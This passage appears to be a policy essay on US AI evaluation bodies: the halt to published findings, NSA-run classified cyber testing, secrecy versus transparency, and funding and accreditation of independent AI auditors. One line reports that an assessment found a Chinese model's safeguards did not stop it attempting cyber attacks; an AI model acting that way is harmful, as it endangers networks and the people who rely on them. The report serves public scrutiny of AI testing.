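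The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber security agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. These details come from a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

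The halt was only partial, since in July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyber attacks. But Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told the centre to study them.

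Some secrecy can be justified, since a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks would interest criminals and foreign governments. Budd, a Republican who wants publication to resume, accepts that the NSA's expertise is essential. Supporters of closer ties to the White House also have a point, since a finding is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it.

Budd argues for publishing because the centre's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products and let other researchers build on it. OpenAI also urged the administration to preserve the centre, possibly out of self-interest, since analysts thought security agencies might slow the release of new models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows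 consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. People who use chatbots for advice about money or health have good reason to share that concern.

The centre's informal line to the White House adds to the concern. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described it in November, citing two anonymous former officials. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders can't rule it out while the reports stay unpublished. An informal arrangement is especially hard to check because it may leave no record of who asked for what.

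Efforts to find out more through Congress and the courts have had little success. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a letter from five Democratic senators about unclear standards for judging models. Khanna requested a response by 1 September explaining the halt. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

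Security concerns justify withholding the details of an attack, but they don't seem to justify a general halt to publication. The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that the centre can publish a serious finding about cyber attacks, and Canada's guidance shows how to separate a finding from the instructions for carrying out an attack. A testing body could also set its publication rules before it knows any results, list every test it completes, and record each request from a politician or company to change or delay a report. An outside reviewer with security clearance could check that record. The British institute needs these protections too, because a future minister might be less willing to let it publish bad news.

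### Who pays and accredits private auditors?

Private auditors are further from politicians but depend on clients to rehire them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in a company they audit. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to its independence. That limit is hard to meet for auditors of the most advanced models, because only a handful of companies build them. It should be much easier for firms that test shops' chatbots, which have thousands of possible clients.

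The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them depend on the companies they examine, and it requires outside payment for AAL-3. Providers could, for example, pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire and assign auditors. Companies could then no longer choose a lenient auditor, though the public body would need protection from political pressure.

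An accreditation body formally checks that auditors are competent and independent, and can withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues suggest an American body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their credentials, and the government would approve its standards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal concerns testing firms, whereas the British government's September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance starts with individuals. The government plans a code of ethics and a skills framework as groundwork for certifying them.

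Either approach needs agreed standards, and Brundage and colleagues find that no sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing advanced AI are generally accepted. Until such criteria exist, a certificate may show only that an auditor follows a procedure, not that the procedure finds faults. An accreditation body could measure how well auditors find faults by giving every applicant the same chatbot with 20 planted faults, then publishing how many faults each applicant found and how many false alarms it raised.
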